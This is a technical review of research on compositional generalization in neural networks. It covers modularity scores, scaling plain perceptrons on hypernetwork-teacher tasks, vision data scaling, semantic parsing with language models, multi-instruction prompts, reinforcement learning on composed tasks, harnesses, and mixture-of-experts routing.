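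### A score that tracks generalization

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested that link in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* with a score called the Compositional Modularity Index (CMI), which measures how consistently a network's internal state responds when one component of the input changes. For example, replacing "walk" with "jump" might have the same internal effect in "walk twice" as in "walk and look left". They estimated the CMI by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the network into another to see their effect.

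In the COGS test, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meaning. Early transformers scored 96–99% on ordinary COGS sentences but only 16–35% on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026). Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured the CMI of four types of transformer, one of them modular, on COGS and SCAN. Across the networks they tested, the correlation between CMI and accuracy on unseen cases was 0.94. CMI also rose earlier in training in architectures with a stronger bias toward modularity.

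The paper also proves a bound. If a network's CMI on the training data is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$, then

$$G_{\text{new}} \le G_{\text{ordinary}} + C(1 - \mathcal{M}_0) + \text{statistical terms}$$

where $G_{\text{new}}$ is the increase in error from training data to new combinations, $G_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the increase from training data to new examples of the same kind, and $C$ is a constant. With a CMI of 0.9, the bound would allow 10 extra percentage points of error if $C$ were 1, and 50 if it were 5. How much the bound guarantees in practice therefore depends on the constant.

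Despite its name, the CMI is closer to a measure of whether a network applies the same rule in different contexts. It does not require separate parts, since a network could respond consistently to each word while using all its weights for every word. Schug and colleagues' theorem allowed a similar case, in which a student generalizes perfectly although each of its modules mixes several of the teacher's. A strong correlation between the CMI and generalization is therefore less surprising, but the score is still useful because it can be computed without answers to the unseen cases.

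### Cause or accompaniment

A correlation of 0.94 means that the CMI accounts for about 88% of the variation in accuracy. Four architectures and two benchmarks make eight combinations, but a correlation of this size needs at least 14 data points to reach the reported significance ($p < 10^{-6}$). The data must therefore include repeated measurements of some combinations, which are probably not independent. The architectures also differ in ways that could affect both the CMI and accuracy.

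Training coverage is another possible common cause. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses a different score, which measures how much a network's representations of different features overlap. The experiments varied the share of distinct SCAN commands in training from 4% to 80% while keeping the number of examples at 100,000. Broader coverage reduced overlap and improved generalization, so overlap and generalization could be correlated even if neither affected the other. However, the score also predicted which commands a single network would get wrong, and differences in coverage between networks can't explain that.

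A better test is to change the internal property directly. An and Du did this for a score of how well a network's representation of a phrase like "jump twice" can be predicted from its representations of the parts. They trained small transformers on a language similar to SCAN, with meaningless words scattered through the commands. Adding a penalty for poor predictions improved the score and raised accuracy on unseen commands ($p = 0.023$).

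This result is hard to interpret because An and Du define the representation of the phrase as the average of the representations of its two parts. A predictor that receives both parts could get a perfect score by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. The penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by keeping internal values small. The unseen commands also contained 5 to 12 verbs, compared with at most two in training, so the test measured performance on longer commands more than on new pairings.

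Switching off parts of a network shows whether it uses them. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), switching off the neurons most important for a property such as colour reduced accuracy on new combinations. But if the network needs those neurons for every coloured object, it would also do worse on familiar combinations, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that having separate neurons for colour makes new combinations possible. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues found that even mature circuits in transformers had limited success with newly added knowledge.

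The clearest evidence of cause comes from changing the wiring, as with the networks divided beforehand in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, which performed well far outside their training range. Their task was to put each of two inputs through its own function, add the results and apply a third function to the sum:

$$y = g\big(h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2)\big)$$

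The divided network had a separate channel for each input, and these channels learned $h_1$ and $h_2$ up to a shift and a change of scale. Two undivided networks, one fully connected and one with a narrow layer in the middle, did not generalize as the divided network did. The structure caused the generalization here, but the researchers knew the right division and built it in, so the result does not establish that raising a modularity score in an ordinary network would have the same effect.

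## Scaling plain networks on compositional tasks

Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two separate adders when one would have been enough, and many transformers fail on new SCAN commands. Larger networks with more varied training might do better, even without built-in modules. Redhardt and colleagues tested this with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

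### Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

Their main task family comes from a hypernetwork teacher like the one in Schug and colleagues' experiments. Each task blends $K$ of the teacher's $M$ weight modules, in proportions between 0.5 and 1, into the first layer of a ReLU network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. All tasks share the network's output weights.

The plain network usually has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, about 3.2 million parameters. Its input is the list of numbers $x$ followed by a description of the task, such as the proportions $z$. Nothing in its wiring separates one module from another. Training draws new values of $x$ at every step, so only the choice of tasks is limited. Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the combinations from training and measured $R^2$ on the withheld combinations, where 1 is perfect and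 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Scores on the withheld combinations rose with the number of training tasks, whether the extra tasks came from withholding fewer combinations or from enlarging the family. The percentages can mislead, because 1% of a large family is still a lot of tasks. For example, 1% of the combinations is about six tasks when each task combines three of 16 modules, too few to learn much from, but about 9,000 when each combines six of 32.

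A better measure is the number of training tasks a network needs to reach an $R^2$ of 0.95 on the remaining tasks. As the researchers added modules, this number grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, for tasks with $K = 4$, 5 and 6 components. The counting argument for reusable parts requires this slower growth. However, the researchers' formal definition concerns growth in $K$, and three values of $K$ are few for establishing a growth rate.

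Larger networks also did consistently better, given enough training tasks, across a range of about 100,000 to 10 million parameters. This was uncertain beforehand, because a larger network has more room to memorize its training tasks, and surplus capacity had sometimes made it harder for hypernetworks to recover a teacher's modules. The same patterns appeared in a second task family, which blended preferences in a grid world. Teachers with three hidden layers made the tasks noticeably harder, but more training tasks still helped.

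Transformers needed fewer distinct training tasks than perceptrons to reach the same score, possibly because attention already has the form of a hypernetwork. So architecture still affects how much data a network needs, even if a plain network can eventually reach that score.

Increasing model size does not help in every setting. *COGITAO* (2025) scaled transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters on visual reasoning tasks and found no noticeable improvement on unseen compositions. The training set stayed at 100,000 examples, so these experiments tested size without more varied data. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models were consistently better at compositional reasoning but not at analogical reasoning, the ability to carry a relation over from one set of items to another. Models of width 128 or 256 were more likely to learn analogies than models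 of width 64 or 512.

### A compact solution exists

Before expecting a plain network to learn the whole family, one might ask whether a network of reasonable size could even represent it. Redhardt and colleagues prove that it can. For any number of modules $M$ and any permitted error $\varepsilon$, there is a ReLU perceptron that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher on every task and has on the order of

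$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

neurons. The proof assumes that the inputs and weights are bounded and that the size of the teacher's small network stays fixed. It builds the perceptron in three steps:

1. Add up the modules' weights in the proportions $z$. This is a weighted sum, which an ordinary layer can compute exactly.
2. Multiply each of the resulting weights by its input. Ordinary layers can't multiply two of their inputs exactly, but they can use the identity $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$ and approximate each square with straight segments. With $n$ segments between 0 and 1, the error in a square is at most $1/(4n^2)$, so ten segments are accurate to within 0.0025.
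3. Add up the products, apply the ReLU and multiply by the shared output weights.

Step 2 has $16 \times 16 = 256$ products, however many modules the teacher has. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore at most doubles the number of neurons. A network that memorized every combination of six modules would have to grow about 113-fold.

The theorem shows that the compact solution exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that memorizing gets more complicated relative to the compact solution as the family of tasks grows. That may well be part of the explanation, but a network can reach a low training error by memorizing only the training tasks, which are a small part of the family. The compact solution is simpler than memorizing the training tasks only if there are enough of them, which fits the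 finding that adding tasks helped.

### Which combinations the training tasks include

The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number. Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing tasks that each combined three of 16 modules. Networks generalized worse when one module never appeared in training, and also when the modules formed two groups that no training task linked. In the second case, no type of network is guaranteed to succeed, because two different teachers can produce identical training data and still disagree on new combinations.

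Scores also dropped noticeably when some modules appeared in only about one training task each. Making a few modules much more common than the others did no harm, so the difficulty seems to come from seeing a module too rarely rather than from imbalance itself. If only one training task contains a module, a network can easily memorize that task without learning what the module contributes in other tasks.

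### Reading the components from the hidden layers

Redhardt and colleagues also varied how they described the task to the network. Some descriptions listed the components plainly, while others scrambled them or gave only examples of inputs and correct answers. They then trained a linear decoder, which predicts the components from a weighted sum of neuron activities, and tested it on withheld combinations. The table shows $R^2$ values for tasks that combined three of 16 modules.

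| Description of the task | Components decoded from the description | Components decoded from the third hidden layer | Score on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of proportions | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| List mixed by a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List passed through a fixed, invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| List with ranges of values swapped (0.63 might become 0.23) | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
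| Examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every kind of description worked, though some of the harder ones needed larger networks. In the last three rows, a linear decoder did much better on the hidden layer than on the description itself, so the networks had apparently learned to separate the components.

Networks also generalized better when the decoder worked better. In hyperteacher experiments with different numbers of training tasks, decoder performance accounted for at least 94% of the variation in scores on unseen combinations. In experiments with different network sizes, it accounted for 84% to 93%, depending on the type of description. In networks that failed to generalize, the components were hard to decode from the deeper layers even when the input was a plain list of them. Separating the components in the input was therefore not enough for generalization, as Liang and colleagues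 also found when they trained networks to draw a spot from its coordinates.

The relationship was weaker in four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues gave them prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt" and had a vision-language model check the pictures for each component. Decodability accounted for the following shares of the variation in success between types of prompt:

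- FLUX.1-dev: 49%
- Stable Diffusion XL: 50%
- Stable Diffusion 3.0 medium: 66%
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium: 76%

This is weaker evidence about how composition works, partly because the numbers are lower. In three of the four models, the decoder also used a layer close to the output, including at late stages of generation. If a picture has no melon in it, that layer's activity probably has no trace of one either, so decodability and success may partly measure the same thing. The researchers also had no control over which combinations were in the generators' training data.

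### Why earlier plain learners failed

These results seem to conflict with two earlier studies by overlapping teams. In Schug and colleagues' experiments, the monolithic methods ANIL and MAML did much worse than hypernetworks on similar tasks. In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024) then trained a plain transformer on tasks that each blended two of six modules. The transformer saw example inputs and answers from a task and had to answer one more input. It fitted the 12 pairs of modules it trained on fairly well, but failed on the other three possible pairs.

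| | ANIL and MAML | Plain transformer | Plain perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the task | 256 examples | Examples | Usually a full description, in one test only examples |
| Size | Similar to the hypernetworks | Two layers of width 128 | Usually four layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Task modules | 8 | 6 | 8 to 32 |
| Possible combinations | 36 | 15 | Up to about 900,000 |
| Result on unseen combinations | About 60% accuracy, as in training | Failure | $R^2$ above 0.95 with enough training tasks |

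ANIL and MAML did badly even on the training tasks. ANIL has to solve every task with the same fixed features, while the teacher's modules change the features. The perceptron receives the task description at its first layer, so everything it computes after that can depend on the task.

The transformer failed on the three unseen pairs, even though a linear decoder could recover the proportions of the modules from its internal activity on those pairs. It therefore represented which task it faced but did not use that information to give the right answer. So decodable components are not sufficient for generalization, even though the two were correlated in perceptrons.

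Kobayashi and colleagues fixed the problem by making the transformer output six numbers, which set the proportions for a learned hypernetwork that computed the answer. They also showed by construction that a simplified transformer can run such a hypernetwork internally once it has the proportions. So the architecture could have expressed the solution, but training didn't produce it.

The plain transformer seems instead to have learned a general method of estimating a function from examples. It did moderately well on functions unrelated to the six modules, and its results on new combinations hardly changed when the training pairs split the modules into two unlinked groups. The hypernetwork version failed completely on the unrelated functions and got much worse when the groups were unlinked, as expected of a network that relied on the modules.

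My best guess from the table is that the failure came from too little variety, since 12 pairs of modules are very few, but no experiment changed variety alone. Lack of a task description can't be the whole explanation, because Redhardt and colleagues' perceptron also succeeded when it received only examples. Size probably isn't either, because although the transformer had about 400,000 weights in its layers, the search for good settings covered up to six layers and twice the width.

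### More images or more combinations

More data meant more distinct tasks in the perceptron experiments, but in computer vision it often means only more pictures. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated these two kinds of increase. Its networks had to identify two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape. Each property had $n$ possible values, and in training each value appeared with only $k$ values of the other. With $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, for example, training might contain only red squares, blue circles and green triangles, in many positions and orientations.

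In that setting, four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. Adding combinations did help, as did adding more values for each property while keeping the total number of pictures the same. The networks' internal features changed along with their accuracy:

| Share of combinations in training | Internal features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
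|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Often fail to identify the properties | About chance |
| 25–75% | Identify each property, but don't combine additively | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Nearly additive | Above 90% on most datasets |

Additive features are ones in which the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are perfectly additive, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. The arithmetic resembles the earlier rank argument for linear networks:

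$$\text{red circle} = \text{red square} - \text{blue square} + \text{blue circle}$$

However, networks trained from scratch developed such features only after seeing most of the combinations. Large pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, had partly additive features and did better than these networks, but they also improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more combinations. The tests were favourable because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test combinations.

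The vision networks' 75% requirement is hard to compare with the perceptrons' success on a small percentage of combinations, because the families differ enormously in size. On a 10 × 10 grid of colours and shapes, 75% is 75 combinations, while 1% of the largest perceptron family is about 9,000. The vision networks also had to extract the properties from pixels, whereas the perceptrons usually received a description of the components.

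### Different sequences that compute the same function

A network can also succeed on a new combination of functions because it gives the same result as one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied tasks that apply several functions in order to a string of letters. Suppose "filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" keeps the most frequent letter and "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, then filter, mode, sort gives the same result as mode, sort, filter. A network that has learned one sequence as a single unit can then produce the right output for the other without having learned what any of the functions does. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent.

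*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) compared small transformers trained in two ways. Direct models learned only from the final output, while step-by-step models also learned from the output of each function. The paper reported that step-by-step models trained on 30 to 100 compositions could handle 3,125 almost perfectly, while direct models had only limited success.

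Pruthi and colleagues used six random letter substitutions so that no two sequences gave the same overall function. Direct models got 0% of unseen sequences right, even with only two functions per sequence. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same tests, so the training data contained enough information to learn the functions.

Adding a function that does nothing made the direct models nearly perfect as well. This function can go in any of seven positions among six substitutions, so there are 5,040 sequences but only 720 different overall functions. If a random 20% of the sequences go into the test set, the chance that a test sequence has none of its six equivalent sequences in training is about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every "unseen" sequence therefore computes a function that the network was trained on.

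Pruthi and colleagues also varied the overlap, using string functions such as sorting and filtering. The table shows how often direct models were right on unseen sequences of six functions.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The 0% row is a very strict test. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they agreed on 1% of inputs, and the researchers grouped all sequences connected by such matches. Sequences in the same group often ended with the same functions, so withholding a whole group probably also withheld certain endings, which would make the test harder for another reason. When the threshold was 95% agreement, direct models scored 84% with nominally no overlap. The letter substitutions don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that direct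 models had not learned to recombine the functions.

Step-by-step models were less accurate when functions appeared in different positions in training and testing, much as the perceptrons scored lower when modules were rare. On the string functions, they sometimes reached the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, which suggests that equivalences encouraged shortcuts. Twelve-layer transformers and a language model fine-tuned to predict the output of programs showed similar trends to the three-layer transformers.

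Near-equivalence between tasks might explain some of the plain perceptrons' success, since two tasks that share five of six modules may give similar answers. Exact equivalence can't explain it, because Redhardt and colleagues require different choices of components to give different functions. The two studies also combine their components differently. A hypernetwork teacher blends all its modules in one step, while each letter substitution in a sequence acts on the result of the previous one. Plain networks learned the blends from final answers alone, but transformers needed training on the intermediate results to handle new sequences of substitutions. Pruthi and colleagues used only six functions at a time, so training on many more might remove that need.

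## Specialized designs, large language models and mixtures of experts

A small network trained on one artificial task has to learn both the parts and how to combine them. A language model has already been trained on huge amounts of text, so it may have learned many of the parts before it is given a new task. Once such models became widely available, researchers could compare them with networks designed specifically to handle new combinations.

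### Designed for composition or pretrained on text

Much of this comparison used semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into a formal language, such as a database query language. CFQ, a dataset of questions about films and people, has difficult test sets in which words and grammar rules are about as common as in training, but their combinations are as different as possible from those in training.

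*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether designs that worked on SCAN also worked on CFQ. One of these designs, CGPS, encodes each word twice, once to represent the word on its own and once to help determine the structure of the command. The paper also tested T5, a pretrained model that had learned to fill gaps in ordinary text.

| Network | SCAN, "add jump" | SCAN, longer outputs | CFQ |
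|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| Small T5, not pretrained | 1.4% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Small T5, pretrained | 84.1% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| Largest T5, pretrained | 98.3% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

CGPS nearly solved "add jump" but did worse on CFQ than a standard transformer. It relies on every symbol in the output corresponding to a word in the input. This is true of SCAN, where "jump" becomes JUMP, but CFQ's database queries contain many symbols that match no word in the input. Pretraining helped on both "add jump" and CFQ, although it made longer outputs harder. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together inside the network, so that "jump" can replace "walk".

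By 2021, specialized designs had recovered. LeAR, a network built to learn how phrases combine, reached 90.9% on CFQ. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 49.5%, or 83.9% when it wrote its answers in a simplified query language closer to English. A large part of the difficulty therefore came from the form of the answer.

Larger models were not an easy alternative. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested models of up to 540 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned models, training them further on the new task, scores on new combinations mostly stayed flat or fell as model size increased, except on CFQ. When they put worked examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but the largest usually still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models.

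One of their examples shows how a larger model can do worse. A calendar program had to handle the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", which combines scheduling with looking up colleagues. The smallest T5 correctly looked up the team. The largest instead titled the event "Team Meeting", treating the whole request as scheduling, a kind of task it had been trained on. Qiu and colleagues didn't see larger models do worse when they left most or all of the model's parameters unchanged, so fine-tuning seems to have been part of the cause.

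### Splitting a sentence before translating it

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, got 95.0% on CFQ without any further training. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, and divided the work into three steps:

1. A series of prompts has the model identify the clauses and phrases in the question.
2. A search program finds between 4 and 35 solved examples that together cover as many of those phrases as possible.
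3. The model translates simpler versions of the question first, such as "What was produced by an art director?", and uses those answers as it works up to the full question.

The method translates whole sentences of increasing length, rather than translating each phrase separately and joining the results, because the same phrase can need different pieces of query in different questions. For example, "art director" describes a person's relation to a particular film in one question and a profession in another.

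On a sample of 500 questions, the model got 94.4% right with this method. It got 80.8% with plain examples in the prompt, and 87.2% when asked to write intermediate steps without first splitting the question. So the model could already handle most of the new combinations, and splitting the questions corrected many of the remaining errors. Some of the gain may have come from better examples, because the researchers chose the examples for the other methods by matching words instead of phrases. The researchers also specified how to split the questions, so this is closer to an oracle decomposition than to a learned one.

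### Many instructions in one prompt

Those models are now several generations old. Current ones do far more but are harder to test on new combinations, because their developers seldom reveal what the training data contained. Recent studies instead test whether a model can still do familiar things when it has to do several at once.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 instructions each. The instructions were of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each one. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all of its instructions together at least half the time when given up to six, but not when given seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which the study didn't include.

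Averaged over all models, the chance of following any one instruction when there were $k$ of them was close to

$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

which is 72% for a single instruction and 41% for eight. Models followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, so the main problem was the accumulation of separate errors and not conflict between particular instructions.

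But independence can't fully explain this. If every model independently followed each instruction 41% of the time, it would follow all eight in fewer than one response in a thousand. The observed rate is much higher, presumably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy instructions with hard ones.

Planning the answer first made no difference. A model could handle one or two more instructions if it was allowed to correct its answer, or if the best of five attempts was counted. Three models often left out the tags meant to mark the final answer, so their scores partly reflect formatting. Since there are about 30 million ways to choose eight of the 36 kinds of instruction, most of the combinations were probably new to the models. But following eight instructions is harder than following one even when the combination is familiar, and the study doesn't separate the effect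 of new combinations from the effect of more instructions.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that the amount of reasoning per task matters. They took unrelated problems that a model had solved three times out of three and put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it got ten at a time, and several smaller models lost more.

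The models wrote less reasoning for each problem when there were more of them. If $T(k)$ is the amount of reasoning per problem with $k$ problems in the prompt, then roughly

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^m$$

with a median $m$ of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that value, each of ten problems gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Long and short problems lost about the same share. Short ones usually had some to spare, while problems that needed long reasoning were more likely to fail.

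We can infer little from these failures about whether the models can recombine skills, because each problem could be solved on its own. But they show that a model can have every skill a prompt calls for and still fail because it puts too little effort into each problem. A low score on a combined task is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks reusable parts.

### Training on single steps or whole solutions

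If combining steps is a skill of its own, practising the steps separately may not be enough to learn it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* with three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

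The tasks involved data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. One group of models was trained on single operations, such as inserting the number 4 into a list. Another was trained on sequences of operations, each applied to the result of the one before. The first group improved on single operations, but not reliably on sequences. The second group improved on sequences and usually did about as well as the first on single operations.

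Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time would complete 30 in a row only 55% of the time. Later operations also start from states that may never have appeared in training on single operations. Both groups had the same number of training steps, but the models trained on sequences had more practice on each operation, because a sequence contains several. This extra practice can't explain the most striking result, which came from a task that computed several branches and then merged them. All the models were nearly perfect on single operations, but those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task as it got larger.

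*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern and offers an explanation. It treats a written solution as a combination of two kinds of reusable step: skills, which are operations on the current result, and routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier results each operation uses. These are steps in a text, and the study didn't examine whether the network keeps separate parameters for them.

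The experiments used 24 skills that each transform a string of letters, and 10 ways of passing results between them. For example, $f_7(f_{11}(x), f_3(x))$ applies two skills to the same string and gives both results to a third. The models first learned to imitate correct solutions with three levels of operations, then trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy on new combinations with four levels.

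| Training | Accuracy at four levels |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then practice on single steps | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then practice on three-level combinations | 42.6% |

Practice on single steps helped somewhat, but practice on combinations helped nearly four times as much. All the models had already imitated combinations, so even the one in the middle row hadn't learned the steps only in isolation. The test used new combinations and an extra level, so it was partly a test of length.

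In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed a third of the skills from the reinforcement-learning stage. Practising those skills in isolation did little to improve performance on deeper combinations that needed them, while practising shallower combinations that included them restored much of the performance. A possible reason comes from their theorem, which guarantees that steps will fit together in a new combination if training included a compatible choice at each point where they meet. Schug and colleagues' theorem similarly requires the training combinations to link all the modules.

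The theory also explains what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. Suppose a model makes a useful choice with probability $p$, and $\Delta$ is how much more often its answers succeed when it makes that choice. Among successful answers, the share containing the choice exceeds $p$ by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\Pr(\text{success})}$$

If the model makes the choice 10% of the time, and succeeds 50% of the time with it and 10% without it, then the choice appears in 36% of successful answers. Training on those answers therefore makes the choice more common. But if the model never makes the choice, it has to learn it by imitation before this training can strengthen it.

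Two further results fit this account. Reinforcement learning gave the best results on new combinations when it used combinations absent from the imitation stage. When the imitation stage had left out some of the skills, accuracy on new three-level combinations was 36% instead of 55%. All of these tasks were artificial, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary reasoning, where the steps are less clearly defined.

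### Dividing the work between calls to a model

Developers usually run a language model inside a program, called a harness, that decides what the model sees on each call and can give it tools, so the model doesn't have to keep a whole task in one continuous text. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests whether training a model inside a harness improves generalization.

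Their main harness, the Recursive Language Model, stores a long input outside the model. A main copy of the model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to other copies and combines their answers. To label every item in a long list, for example, the main copy can write a loop that sends out a few items at a time. If the list is eight times as long, the loop runs more times, but each copy still gets a short, familiar task.

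Zhang and colleagues trained this system with reinforcement learning on six kinds of short task and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the short and long versions rose together. The same model without a harness often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. A harness that could run code but couldn't call other copies of the model also did well when a short program could solve the task. It had more trouble when the task required reading and judging every item, so the calls to other copies did contribute.

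What the system learned also carried over to new subjects if the same plan still worked. For example, training on questions about one kind of text helped it sort spam messages. What it learned carried over only weakly to tasks that needed a different plan. On eight harder benchmarks, the same training raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, from 46.1 to 48.5. Training on artificial tasks that called for suitable plans raised it to 58.5, but Zhang and colleagues had designed those tasks with the eight benchmarks in mind.

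They also tested combinations of whole tasks by chaining four together, so that the model had to solve each task to receive the next. The trained model, RLM-27B, could solve 97.5% of these tasks separately. In the default condition, it worked through the chain in one growing text. In the second, the researchers hinted that it should hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system, and in the third, they trained it to do so.

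| Share of four-task chains fully solved | One continuous run | Hint to hand over | Training to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

Handing over parts of the work helped only the model that could already solve the separate tasks, and only after training. Being able to divide the work was not enough, much as networks with built-in modules often failed to learn what each module should do. Even 77.5% is below the 90% expected if the model solved every task in a chain as reliably as it did alone.

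In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose taking this kind of division much further. They would replace large general models with societies of small specialist models, coordinated by a model that divides up each request. The proposal needs tests on new combinations of specialists before anyone can say how well these systems would generalize.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) still describes the benefit of reusable components for unfamiliar combinations as a hypothesis. It also describes one way reuse can go wrong. A driving system must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so it can make correct decisions even if it represents pedestrians as red lights. If engineers then reuse its vision component in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights, the ambulance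 could fail to stop for pedestrians. The component's results in the original car would not reveal this problem.

### How a mixture of experts works

The most widely used modular architecture is the mixture of experts, which is used inside language models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each layer has one block of neurons that processes every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture of experts replaces this block with many blocks of similar or smaller size, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

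If $x$ is the vector that represents a token, the router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i \cdot x$, where $r_i$ is a list of learned weights. It then selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-$k$ selection. In a common version, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\, h_i(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i \cdot x}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{r_j \cdot x}}$$

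where $h_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. With 64 experts and $k = 2$, the layer stores 64 blocks but runs only two for each token. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters while hardly changing the active parameters, the ones that process a given token.

A router trained only to predict text can collapse onto a few experts, which also overloads the computers that run them. Developers often add a load-balancing term to the training error. For $N$ experts and a router that picks one at a time, a standard form is

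$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert before selection, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts are used equally, the penalty equals $\alpha$. If one of them gets every token with probability 1, it equals $4\alpha$. Gradient descent lowers the penalty mainly by reducing the probabilities that the router gives to experts that receive many tokens.

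Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, call mixtures of experts standard in state-of-the-art systems. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.6, two of the models in Vasileva's test, use them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Zhang and colleagues trained in their experiments on longer tasks, also uses them. It has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.

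An "expert" need not correspond to a subject like chemistry or a skill like addition. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, and neither the prediction error nor the load-balancing term requires that kind of specialization. The architecture could express a great many combinations, since there are 2,016 ways to choose two of 64 experts in a single layer, but this doesn't show that training uses them to recombine skills.

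### What additional experts improve

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts improves memory much more than reasoning. They give theoretical reasons for both the larger effect on memory and the smaller effect on reasoning.

Suppose a one-layer model whose internal vectors have $m$ entries has to memorize arbitrary labels for $n$ sequences. A dense model needs about $n$ parameters and uses all of them for every sequence. A mixture of experts also needs about $n$ in total, but as few as $\sqrt{nm}$ can be active at a time, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million sequences and $m = 100$, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million. The router in the proof just divides the sequences into groups of about the same size, so experts can reduce the number of active parameters needed for memorization even when the division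 of work has no meaning.

The reasoning task was to determine whether a graph contains a two-step path between two given points. A one-layer transformer collects information about the graph's connections into an internal vector before the router chooses an expert. All the experts receive the same vector, so adding more of them can't restore information that didn't fit into it. A slightly wider dense model can solve the task. At the same total number of parameters, a mixture with 64 experts has vectors about an eighth as wide as the dense model's.

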